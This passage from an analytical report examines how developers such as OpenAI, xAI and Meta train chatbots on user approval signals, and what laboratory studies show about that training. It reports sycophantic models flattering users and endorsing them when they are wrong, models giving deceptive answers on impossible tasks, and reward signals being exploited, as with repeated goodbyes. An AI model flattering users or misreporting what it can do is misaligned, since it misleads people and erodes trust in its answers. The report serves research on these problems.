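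Outsiders can therefore test whether the model has the habit, and how well the instruction suppresses it, by counting mentions of goblins in its output with and without the instruction. They can't test where the habit came from because they have no access to the reward scores or to the models OpenAI saved during training.

OpenAI also did not report an ablation, which would have meant retraining a model without the Nerdy reward. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less after the company retired the personality, but that mainly shows how many of the mentions came from people using the Nerdy prompt. Some other cause could also have increased mentions of the creatures with and without the prompt at the same time. Still, OpenAI's explanation is probably right, since the reward comparison, the parallel increase and the contaminated fine-tuning data fit together well. It is much better supported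 than the explanation for GPT-4o.

In the post, OpenAI does not disclose the weight of the Nerdy reward, list the other rewards, or explain how it calculated the score. The closest it came to giving a quantity was writing that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures."

The method would suit the GPT-4o case well. OpenAI could compare how the thumbs-based reward and the primary reward signal scored flattering and candid answers to the same prompts. This would show whether the thumbs-based reward favoured flattery and the primary signal restrained it, as the company claimed in May 2025. OpenAI may not have been able to do this quickly then, since it says the later goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour. It could do so now if it still has the old answers and reward models.

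### Rewards in the GPT-5 system card

In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months after the GPT-4o posts, OpenAI said it had scored the model's responses for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real use, and then used the scores as a reward signal in training. More sycophantic responses presumably earned lower rewards.

The card compares GPT-4o with two GPT-5 models, the fast gpt-5-main and the slower reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paid users.

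The drop from 0.145 to 0.052 is a 64% reduction, so the test and the live measurement roughly agree. This is some evidence that the model did not just learn to behave well on test prompts. But both results and the reward may use the same definition of sycophancy, and OpenAI does not say who or what assigned the scores. If one model assigned them all, any flattery it missed would not have been penalised in training or counted in either result.

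It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new reward. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and OpenAI might also have given user approval less weight or none. The card's section on sycophancy doesn't mention the thumbs signal.

In the invented budget example from earlier, the flattering answer won narrowly at the higher approval weight. The candid answer wins if the developer lowers that weight, or if the developer keeps it and subtracts 0.1 from the flattering answer as a sycophancy penalty. An outsider who saw only the candid answer could not tell which the developer had done. With the penalty, training would still reward the model for pleasing users in any way the penalty didn't catch.

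OpenAI described another reward that probably conflicts with user approval. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. A user who wanted the task done may well give such an answer a thumbs-down.

The reward seems to have worked, but mostly in familiar settings. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, the older reasoning model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%, and on coding tasks they were 47% and 17%. These tests closely resemble the situations in which the model had received the reward. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer. Recall, the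 share of such questions on which the model correctly abstained, rose from 44% to 53%.

OpenAI says its "safe-completions" approach seeks to maximise helpfulness within the limits of its safety policy. Taken literally, this means no amount of helpfulness can make up for breaching those limits, whereas under a weighted sum of the two aims, a sufficiently helpful answer could make up for being somewhat unsafe. The company reports that the approach improved both safety and helpfulness in internally controlled experiments and in comparisons with o3. The controlled experiments are better evidence than a before-and-after comparison of two products, and OpenAI could have presented the same kind of experiment for sycophancy.

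### User behaviour and the GPT-5 router

The GPT-5 card describes one use of user behaviour in training. ChatGPT had a router that decided whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer a question. OpenAI trained it continuously on "real signals", including when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness.

These signals trained the router to choose which model would answer a question, without directly changing what either model wrote. If users liked one model's flattering answers to personal questions, the router could learn to send that model more of those questions, but it could not make the model more flattering. The potential harm is therefore smaller than if the model itself were rewarded for user approval.

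Switching models is also a more specific signal than a thumbs-down, since someone who moves from the fast model to the reasoning model has probably decided that the question needed more thought. Preference rates are closer to the side-by-side choices in the Wall Street Journal's account of LUPO, and carry the same risk that users choose the more pleasing answer. OpenAI included correctness as a counterweight but did not say how much each signal counted. Because training was continuous, the balance between them could have changed without a new model or system card.

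### Model judges and live users at xAI

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has been fairly open about what it rewards. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company announced that it had used reinforcement learning to optimise the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. It used advanced reasoning models as reward models to evaluate the answers.

From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI also gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users without announcing it, and ran blind comparisons with the previous model. Users preferred Grok 4.1 in 64.78% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.6 in the Bradley-Terry model. Grok 4.1 also took first place on LM Arena, the leaderboard that Altman wanted OpenAI to top, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

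xAI presents the users' choices as an evaluation, which would make them a launch metric. The announcement contains no statement that they served as a reward, and no statement that they did not. xAI tested several preliminary versions over the two weeks, and it may have used what it learned from one to adjust the next. The model judges may also have brought in human approval indirectly. A language model that has itself learned from people's preferences is likely to share some of them, and xAI did not publish the instructions it gave its judges.

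One of xAI's examples shows how hard it is to reward warmth without rewarding flattery. A user wrote only that they missed their cat so much it hurt. The previous model expressed sympathy and asked for a favourite memory. Grok 4.1 wrote a longer and more vivid reply that included the line "You gave them a good life, and they knew it." The model knew nothing about the cat's life, but most people would find the line kind, and a friend might say it too. A judge of emotional intelligence could score it highly, as a grieving user probably would, while a strict grader of sycophancy might mark it down.

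The preference figure measures how much users liked the finished model. It does not separate the effects of the personality reward, the helpfulness reward, and xAI's work on factual errors.

### What Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that clicking a thumbs button makes a coding session available for training, just as it does a chat. This leaves open whether Claude learns to write more answers like those that received a thumbs-up.

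Anthropic's earlier statements about Claude 4 have the same ambiguity. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reproduces a passage in which the company lists data from users who have opted in among its training sources, and also mentions paid contractors and data-labelling services. Elsewhere, Anthropic says that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Here the company does say that it uses people's choices between answers, but those people are paid workers.

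Anthropic has published instructions for raters in past research. Stanford CRFM gave the company no credit for them because it was unclear whether they still applied. That seems right, since such instructions can reveal a lot about which responses a reward model learns to score highly, but only if the developer still uses them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted outside testers, and then open it to a small portion of its users. Google could collect users' reactions at this last stage, before a full release, but it does not specify in the statement which reactions it measures or what it does with them. Google was also late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public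 commitments (Stanford HAI).

Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI. Developers normally describe the rewards they used in such a report, so its absence is not evidence that user feedback played no part. Meta's researchers disclosed far more in their paper on heart reactions, which gives the weights they tried.

Each of these statements would be accurate whether the company used clicks in any of the three ways or in none of them, so they are not denials.

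### The named rewards compared

| Reward | Weight given? | Evidence of its effect | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings in GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | An early assessment without figures | Nothing about the cause, even while the model was available |
| "Nerdy" personality (OpenAI) | No | Scores for answers with and without creature words; no retraining without the reward | How often models mention creatures |
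| Low sycophancy in GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | Comparison with GPT-4o, which differed in many other ways | How sycophantic the answers are, by the outsider's own measure |
| Admitting that a task is impossible, in GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | Comparison with o3, mostly on tasks like those in training | Behaviour on other impossible tasks |
| Switching, preferences and correctness in the GPT-5 router (OpenAI) | No | No figures alongside the description | Little, since the router kept changing |
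| Style, personality, helpfulness and alignment in Grok 4.1 (xAI) | No | Users' preference for the whole model | Whether other people also prefer it |

Most entries in the table concern OpenAI, partly because it has had more to explain. A company that names its rewards attracts questions that a company that discloses less avoids, so the number of entries is a poor guide to which developer relies most on user approval.

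In each case, outsiders can at best test the model's behaviour. To confirm that the sycophancy reward made GPT-5 less flattering, independent researchers would need a version trained without it, or at least the reward's scores for a sample of answers. OpenAI looked at similar scores when it investigated the goblins. If it had published a sample of them with the answers, others could have repeated part of the analysis without OpenAI revealing its whole training process.

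### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest comparison of what AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. For the December 2025 edition, they scored 13 companies on the flagship model each had that May.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, with 14. The average fell partly because the questions were tougher. Wan and colleagues revised or replaced all but nine of their indicators, and 55 were entirely new. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

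No indicator calls for a list of reward components or their weights. The closest, "Model objectives", calls for a clear description of what each training stage is meant to achieve. About half the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Another indicator covers which of a company's products supplied usage data for training, and a third covers which capabilities the company specifically optimised for in post-training. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed those capabilities.

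OpenAI received no points on any of these three. Its flagship for the Index was o3, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI disclosed neither the training objectives nor the sources of usage data. When asked to describe the stages of training, the company pointed to a passage about how much more computing power it had put into reinforcement learning, but the scorers found no substantive information in it. These scores are consistent with the GPT-4o posts, which concern a different model, but they show that OpenAI's openness after the rollback didn't extend to its flagship.

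Anthropic did little better on training. It earned at most three of the 34 points for the resources and methods behind its model, all for indicators about acquiring data, so it received none for describing its training stages or objectives. Unlike OpenAI, it got a point for telling users how it uses their data.

Companies that let anyone download their models' weights scored higher on average, but DeepSeek received only 32 points and Alibaba 26. These weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. They are different from reward weights, which a developer can keep private while publishing the parameters. Researchers can study a model in much more detail when they have its parameters, but to repeat the training they would need the data, the rewards and the code. IBM was the only company in the Index to release code with which others could train and run its model.

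IBM also earned every available point for resources and methods, so a company can clearly meet the Index's standards for full disclosure. Those standards still require little detail about rewards. Stanford CRFM's sample answer for "Model objectives" describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in one sentence, as a stage that aligns the model's outputs with human preference judgements. For usage data, developers need only name the products. A developer could earn both points by writing that it trains on conversations from its chatbot and aligns the model with human preferences, without disclosing whether a thumbs-up had ever counted as a reward.

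## Meta's experiment with published reward weights

In their 2025 paper on heart reactions, Han and colleagues at Meta published the weight of a reward based on user feedback, the weights of the two other rewards used with it, and how real users responded when the first weight changed. The Index does not cover this information. The researchers trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight of the user-feedback reward, and tested all three in Meta AI, the company's chatbot. No other large developer appears to have published both a weight and its effect.

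### Why Meta chose hearts

A user of Meta AI can press and hold a message to add a heart. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They judged that link by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day.

They compared hearts with thumbs ratings in a logistic regression that controlled for the number of prompts a user sent on the first day and other factors. When a user's first-day ratio of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 1.08 times as high. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs up and 0.93 for thumbs down. For a user who would otherwise have a 50% chance of staying, an odds ratio of 1.08 means a chance of about 52%.

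This correlation is weak evidence that hearts measure satisfaction. People who like a chatbot will leave hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that a better answer caused either. Ten percentage points is also a very large change for such a rare reaction. If the ratio means hearts per message, the largest increase in the experiment, from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%, even if hearts did cause people to stay. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the three models. Still, Meta preferred hearts partly for their link with returning users, so a business measure influenced the reward before training began.

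### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the answer, and a label for whether the answer received a heart. They raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% of the examples, about a hundred times the share in real use.

On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored 0.85 on a standard measure of discrimination. This means that it gives a random answer with a heart a higher score than a random answer without one 85% of the time. But the two answers come from different conversations, so the model may partly be detecting the kind of conversation in which people leave hearts.

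Han and colleagues also checked whether the scores could predict users' reactions to a whole chatbot. For ten earlier models, none trained directly on hearts, they compared each model's average score on 10,000 prompts with the change in how often users gave it hearts in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. Meta redacted the numbers on the chart, so readers can't tell how large the changes were.

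The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because users rarely reacted to them with a heart. Filtering the training data for unsafe examples helped only marginally, so the researchers left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

### What the weights applied to

The other two rewards came from models trained on annotators' choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In all three runs, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline run, 0.1 in the "moderate" run and 0.3 in the "aggressive" run.

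For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, a reward model picked the best, and the model trained on that one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Han and colleagues used a variant of a framework that *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, 2024) presented as a way to tackle reward hacking when a developer has many objectives, but they combined the objectives by simple mixing. One round of training took one or two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. A large developer could repeat a round of that size with one reward removed.

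Each reward had its own prompts, so its weight was roughly its share of the training rather than a multiplier on an answer's score. Annotators and users supplied the prompts for helpfulness, the safety prompts were adversarial, and the prompts for hearts came from real use of Meta AI. Han and colleagues refer to an "optimization budget", but they don't specify whether a weight changed the number of prompts or the size of each update.

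They describe the two runs as having 10% and 30% weight on hearts. That would be right if the weights in each run added up to one, but they add up to 1.1 and 1.3. The actual shares are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.7+0.3+0.1} = 9.1\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.7+0.3+0.3} = 23.1\%.$$

The weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 63.6% in the moderate run and 53.8% in the aggressive one. In the aggressive run, hearts and safety had equal shares. The same dilution may have weakened OpenAI's primary reward signal in GPT-4o, but outsiders can't calculate by how much without the weights.

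### Results with live users

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three models, and each model answered at least one million prompts. The table combines the live results with Han and colleagues' offline tests. The shares are calculated from the weights, and the confidence intervals are converted to percentages of the baseline rate of heart reactions.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
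| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of total weight | 0% | 9.1% | 23.1% |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In a million prompts, the baseline model would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate model 1,097 and the aggressive model 1,280. Han and colleagues calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent. But Meta assigned users, not individual prompts, to the models, and one user can leave many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The interval for the 28% increase would still exclude zero if it were considerably wider, but the interval for the 9.7% increase might not, since it already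 comes close to zero.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are informative. A gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means they would prefer it about 56% of the time. The loss in the aggressive run is real but moderate. These figures are estimates of what annotators would prefer, based on a reward model's scores.

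In their introduction, the researchers claim an increase in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Their figures don't support this for the aggressive model, which had the 28% increase but also lost the most helpfulness. The claim fits the moderate model better, but that model's safety violations also rose.

### A dose-response relation

Tripling the weight from 0.1 to 0.3, with the other weights unchanged, almost tripled the gain in hearts. By the researchers' own method, the difference between the two runs is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Because only one weight changed, this is much stronger evidence that the reward caused the change than a comparison of two products that differ in many ways.

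The side effects grew at different rates. Compared with the aggressive model, the moderate model had about a third of the increase in hearts, a little over a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and about three-fifths of the increase in goodbyes. Both models trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and safety violations were about equally high in both. An outsider who knew only that Meta had rewarded hearts could not have predicted which effects a small weight would produce. With only three runs, it is uncertain how each effect changes with the weight, and small differences, such as those in safety, could come from chance variation between runs.

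The loss of helpfulness has two possible causes. Rewarding hearts might have taught the model habits that made its answers less useful, or the model might have had less training on helpfulness. Han and colleagues favour the second explanation, writing that more training on hearts leaves less for the other objectives. Consistent with this, they found that predicted hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated in general. They could have separated the causes by adding a run that gave hearts 23.1% of the training without reducing the amount of training on helpfulness.

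### Goodbyes and a warmer tone

In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart reaction. The model trained at the higher weight, called the aggressive model, used the word nearly four times as often as the baseline. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive model said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues saw this kind of repetition only in the aggressive model, most often when the prompt was unclear.

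The separate prompts probably contributed. Responses to hearts prompts received no helpfulness score, so the model wasn't penalized for unhelpfully saying goodbye to somebody who had just arrived. The researchers limited the problem by lowering the weight and left a helpfulness requirement for future work.

The fall in follow-up questions shows that rewarding approval and rewarding engagement can change a model's behavior in different ways. A company that wanted longer conversations would be unlikely to train its chatbot to stop asking questions and say goodbye. ChatGPT has a habit of ending answers with several suggestions, which The Decoder connected to growth targets. Training Meta's model on hearts had nearly the opposite effect.

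The answers also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and an automatic sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users had already left hearts most often. An average over all of Meta AI's uses therefore understates the reward's effect on emotional conversations.

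### Sycophancy and release

Han and colleagues tested tone, length, helpfulness and safety, but not sycophancy. None of their tests would show whether the model had become more likely to agree with a false claim or praise a bad plan. Tone doesn't show this because a cheerful answer can still correct a mistake. The reward model's trouble with facts is a reason to worry, because a reward that can't distinguish true answers from false ones won't discourage pleasant falsehoods. One answer that the reward model scored highly ended by telling the user to "know you're loved". Meta could find out whether training on hearts produced sycophancy by giving all three models the same questions from users who are mistaken and counting how often each model agrees.

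The paper also does not state whether, after the test, Meta released either of the models trained on hearts, or whether it adopted the release check that the researchers proposed.

Meta did not release the reward model, and Han and colleagues don't give the size of the KL penalty. Outsiders can check the arithmetic and criticise the design, but they can't score new answers for predicted hearts or repeat the training.

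### Two earlier experiments

Academic researchers had published reward weights before. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues trained small chatbots on conversations between people and earlier bots. They listed eight rewards with weights that add up to one. Four rewards, weighted 0.15 each, were for avoiding repetition and staying close to the user's message. The other four, weighted 0.10 each, were for the user's laughter and positive sentiment and for the bot's questions and positive sentiment. The researchers tried three sets of weights, chose one by hand, and used it for all the models they trained on the combined rewards. The paper does not show how a different weight would have changed the result.

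The researchers also trained bots on one reward at a time and had 80 paid workers rate the bots in the study. The bot rewarded only for its own positive sentiment got the lowest overall rating of the eight bots compared, although the margins of error were wide. Another bot learned from votes cast with like and dislike buttons, but people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal, even though the researchers had encouraged them to vote.

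Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, tested choosing answers directly for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or ask for a different answer. The app generated four answers and showed the one with the highest score. Meta later used the same best-of-four selection in training, but Chai applied it while people were chatting, so it did not change the chatbot itself and there was no reward weight to publish.

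Choosing answers predicted to keep the conversation going made conversations 23.6% longer and raised 30-day retention by 12.1%. Choosing answers that users were predicted not to reject made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two predictions raised retention by 30.3%. Rewards for "engagement" can therefore have quite different effects, and a developer that disclosed one would have to specify which behaviour the reward predicted. Irvine and colleagues did not test whether the more engaging answers were accurate or good for users.

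### User signals in Meta's character chatbots

Meta has since described a product that it did release, in which people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* on 15 versions of the model behind it, developed from January 2024. They tried predicting five user signals, including hearts, and concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because models could exploit them too easily. They used only the predictions of thumbs-ups and of whether users would continue the conversation, and only to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

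Han and colleagues had been more optimistic, thinking that a lower weight could contain the problem. Nie and colleagues based their conclusion partly on a small study and the failure of version 12. A reward model trained on user traffic rated that version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but in the live test a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

For reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues relied mainly on a model of trained annotators' choices, which they call their "primary reward signal". OpenAI said that its own "primary reward signal" had restrained sycophancy, but Meta's annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, so Meta's signal would not necessarily discourage flattery. Nie and colleagues also describe a composite reward that combines the annotators' preferences with predicted user signals, but they do not give the weights.

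They claim that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and that this reproduces the sycophancy problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT. They don't measure the sycophancy, though, and their examples of flattery are "thank you" and "have a good night". These resemble the goodbyes in Han and colleagues' experiment more than they resemble GPT-4o's validation of users' doubts and impulsive plans.

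## Laboratory studies of what rewarding approval teaches a model

Nie and colleagues attributed sycophancy to thumbs-ups but didn't measure it, and Han and colleagues trained a model on hearts without testing whether it flattered people more. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update requires that users rate sycophantic answers higher, that a reward built from their ratings keeps that bias, and that training on the reward makes the model more sycophantic. Controlled experiments by other researchers support each step, though only under some conditions. None used OpenAI's mixture of rewards, so they can make its explanation plausible but can't confirm it.

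### How people rate sycophantic answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the endorsing or critical version. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing version, in points on seven-point scales.

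| Effect on | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply credited to a human or an AI (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Stated likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

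People rated the sycophantic answers higher in all three experiments, but the answers changed their view of the dispute more than their view of the chatbot. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. In the imagined disputes, the sycophantic answers made people surer of a position the forum had rejected. The live chats are harder to interpret because nobody had judged those conflicts, and some participants may well have been in the right.

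Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) also compared two extremes. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Most people would rather hear that they behaved well than that they behaved immorally, and the result doesn't show how either answer would compare with a balanced one. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

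In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. The task resembles the side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT reportedly collects, except that participants compared whole conversations. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A reward model that learned one score for each chatbot from these choices would rank the sycophantic one first, and a model trained on those scores would flatter everyone, including the almost half of participants who preferred another chatbot.

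In the same study, participants who had used a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who had used a neutral one. The two groups rated their satisfaction at 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7, respectively, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, objected that researchers were measuring sycophancy without asking how people perceive it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied both sycophancy and how people perceive it in everyday tasks. They prepared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one that put accuracy first, and two that were mildly or strongly sycophantic. On a benchmark, the accuracy-first version agreed with users' stated views 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic version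 89.5%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written.

Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for more flattery. Still, these ratings suggest that an approval reward would make a blunt model more agreeable. They give less reason to expect it to make an already agreeable assistant more sycophantic, which is what OpenAI says happened in April 2025. The difference may be due to subject matter, since participants discussed plastic bags and a mixed-up headphone order rather than personal problems, and in Meta's live test the reward for hearts had its largest effect in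 emotional conversations.

The harm was also less clear in these tasks, where the four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails, as graded by a language model. But the sycophantic versions were much less reliable on factual questions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

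Some people object to flattery once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' posts about ChatGPT, in which some complained that constant validation made its feedback meaningless, while others valued the support. But many users may not notice flattery before they give a response a thumbs-up. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

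All these ratings also come from paid participants who were required to answer. In a real product, only a small minority of users rate responses, and nobody has shown that their tastes match the average participant's.

### How the preference gets into a reward model

The vignettes in Cheng and colleagues' experiments used replies in which GPT-4o had sided with posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. That version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Eleven models from several companies sided with such posters in 51% of cases on average. This tendency could result from a bias in the preference data that all these companies use, but not from a reward that OpenAI introduced in April 2025.

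Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found signs of such a bias well before the GPT-4o episode. They showed that five AI assistants were sycophantic in four kinds of task. In existing data on human preferences, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored such an answer higher. Choosing answers by a reward model's scores sometimes led to less truthful answers.

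Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases the problem. Take a prompt in which the user has a false belief, and suppose that before reinforcement learning a share $p$ of the model's answers agree with it. By Lambert's formula for an ideally trained model, where $R$ is an answer's total reward and $\beta$ the penalty for drift, the new share $p'$ satisfies

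$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the answers that agree with the user and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the average over those that correct the mistake. Sycophancy rises if the first average is larger and falls if the second is. If the ratio is 2, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 33% of the time, while one that agreed 0.1% of the time will only reach 0.2%. Training needs some sycophancy to start from.

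When training is weak, meaning that $\beta$ is large, whether it shifts the model towards agreement or correction depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, the gap between these averages is the weighted sum of the components' gaps. In the invented budget example, the flattering answer won once its lead on approval, multiplied by the weight, exceeded the candid answer's lead on accuracy. This may explain OpenAI's claim about its primary reward signal, since a component that favours correction can keep a model correcting users until a component that favours agreement outweighs it.

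Strong training can reverse the result even if the weights stay the same. For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which flatters very skilfully, scores 3. Correcting answers then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.3. With $\beta$ at 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 0.8. With $\beta$ at 0.5, which makes training stronger, it multiplies them by about 5.6, because the rare high scores dominate the exponential average. A developer that checked only average scores would miss this reversal.

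Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to how people choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, measured as the average log-odds in favour of agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the data and there is enough of it, the reward model favours agreement exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, if raters chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the error was glaring, the average would be slightly negative.

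To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added either a wrong answer suggested by the user or a user's challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that went along with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers also had a model write several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

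The reward models scored truthful answers higher in most cases, so training on human preferences may not make a model more sycophantic on every question. But a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts than its fine-tuned predecessor. The tests covered factual mistakes, not praise for a bad business plan or validation of someone's anger, which were closer to the complaints about GPT-4o. None of the reward models was OpenAI's.

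Shapira and colleagues suspect that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares any mistake in the prompt. This would apply to thumbs ratings, since users always rate answers to their own prompts, whereas paid raters often judge answers to other people's. The researchers did not test this, but one could do so by having people rate answers to their own questions, having strangers rate the same answers, and training a reward model on each set of ratings.

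They also derive a penalty on agreement with false beliefs as a remedy. The penalty that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible is $\beta \log(m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}})$ whenever that is positive. In the flattery example, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalty is about 0.86. OpenAI's sycophancy reward for GPT-5 may work similarly, though the company has not explained how it set the size. Such a penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. It also does not remove any sycophancy the model had before this training.

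Models may already be considerably sycophantic before they are rewarded for approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of models from five families, from pretraining through fine-tuning and preference training to release. Models that had only been pretrained largely did not drop a correct answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version showed this behavior. If those versions include some with supervised fine-tuning alone, as the wording implies, the behavior can begin before any reward for approval. The researchers also found a separate form of sycophancy with a different origin. These findings make it more credible that several changes contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, and that removing one reward would not have eliminated all of it.

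### Training on simulated thumbs ratings

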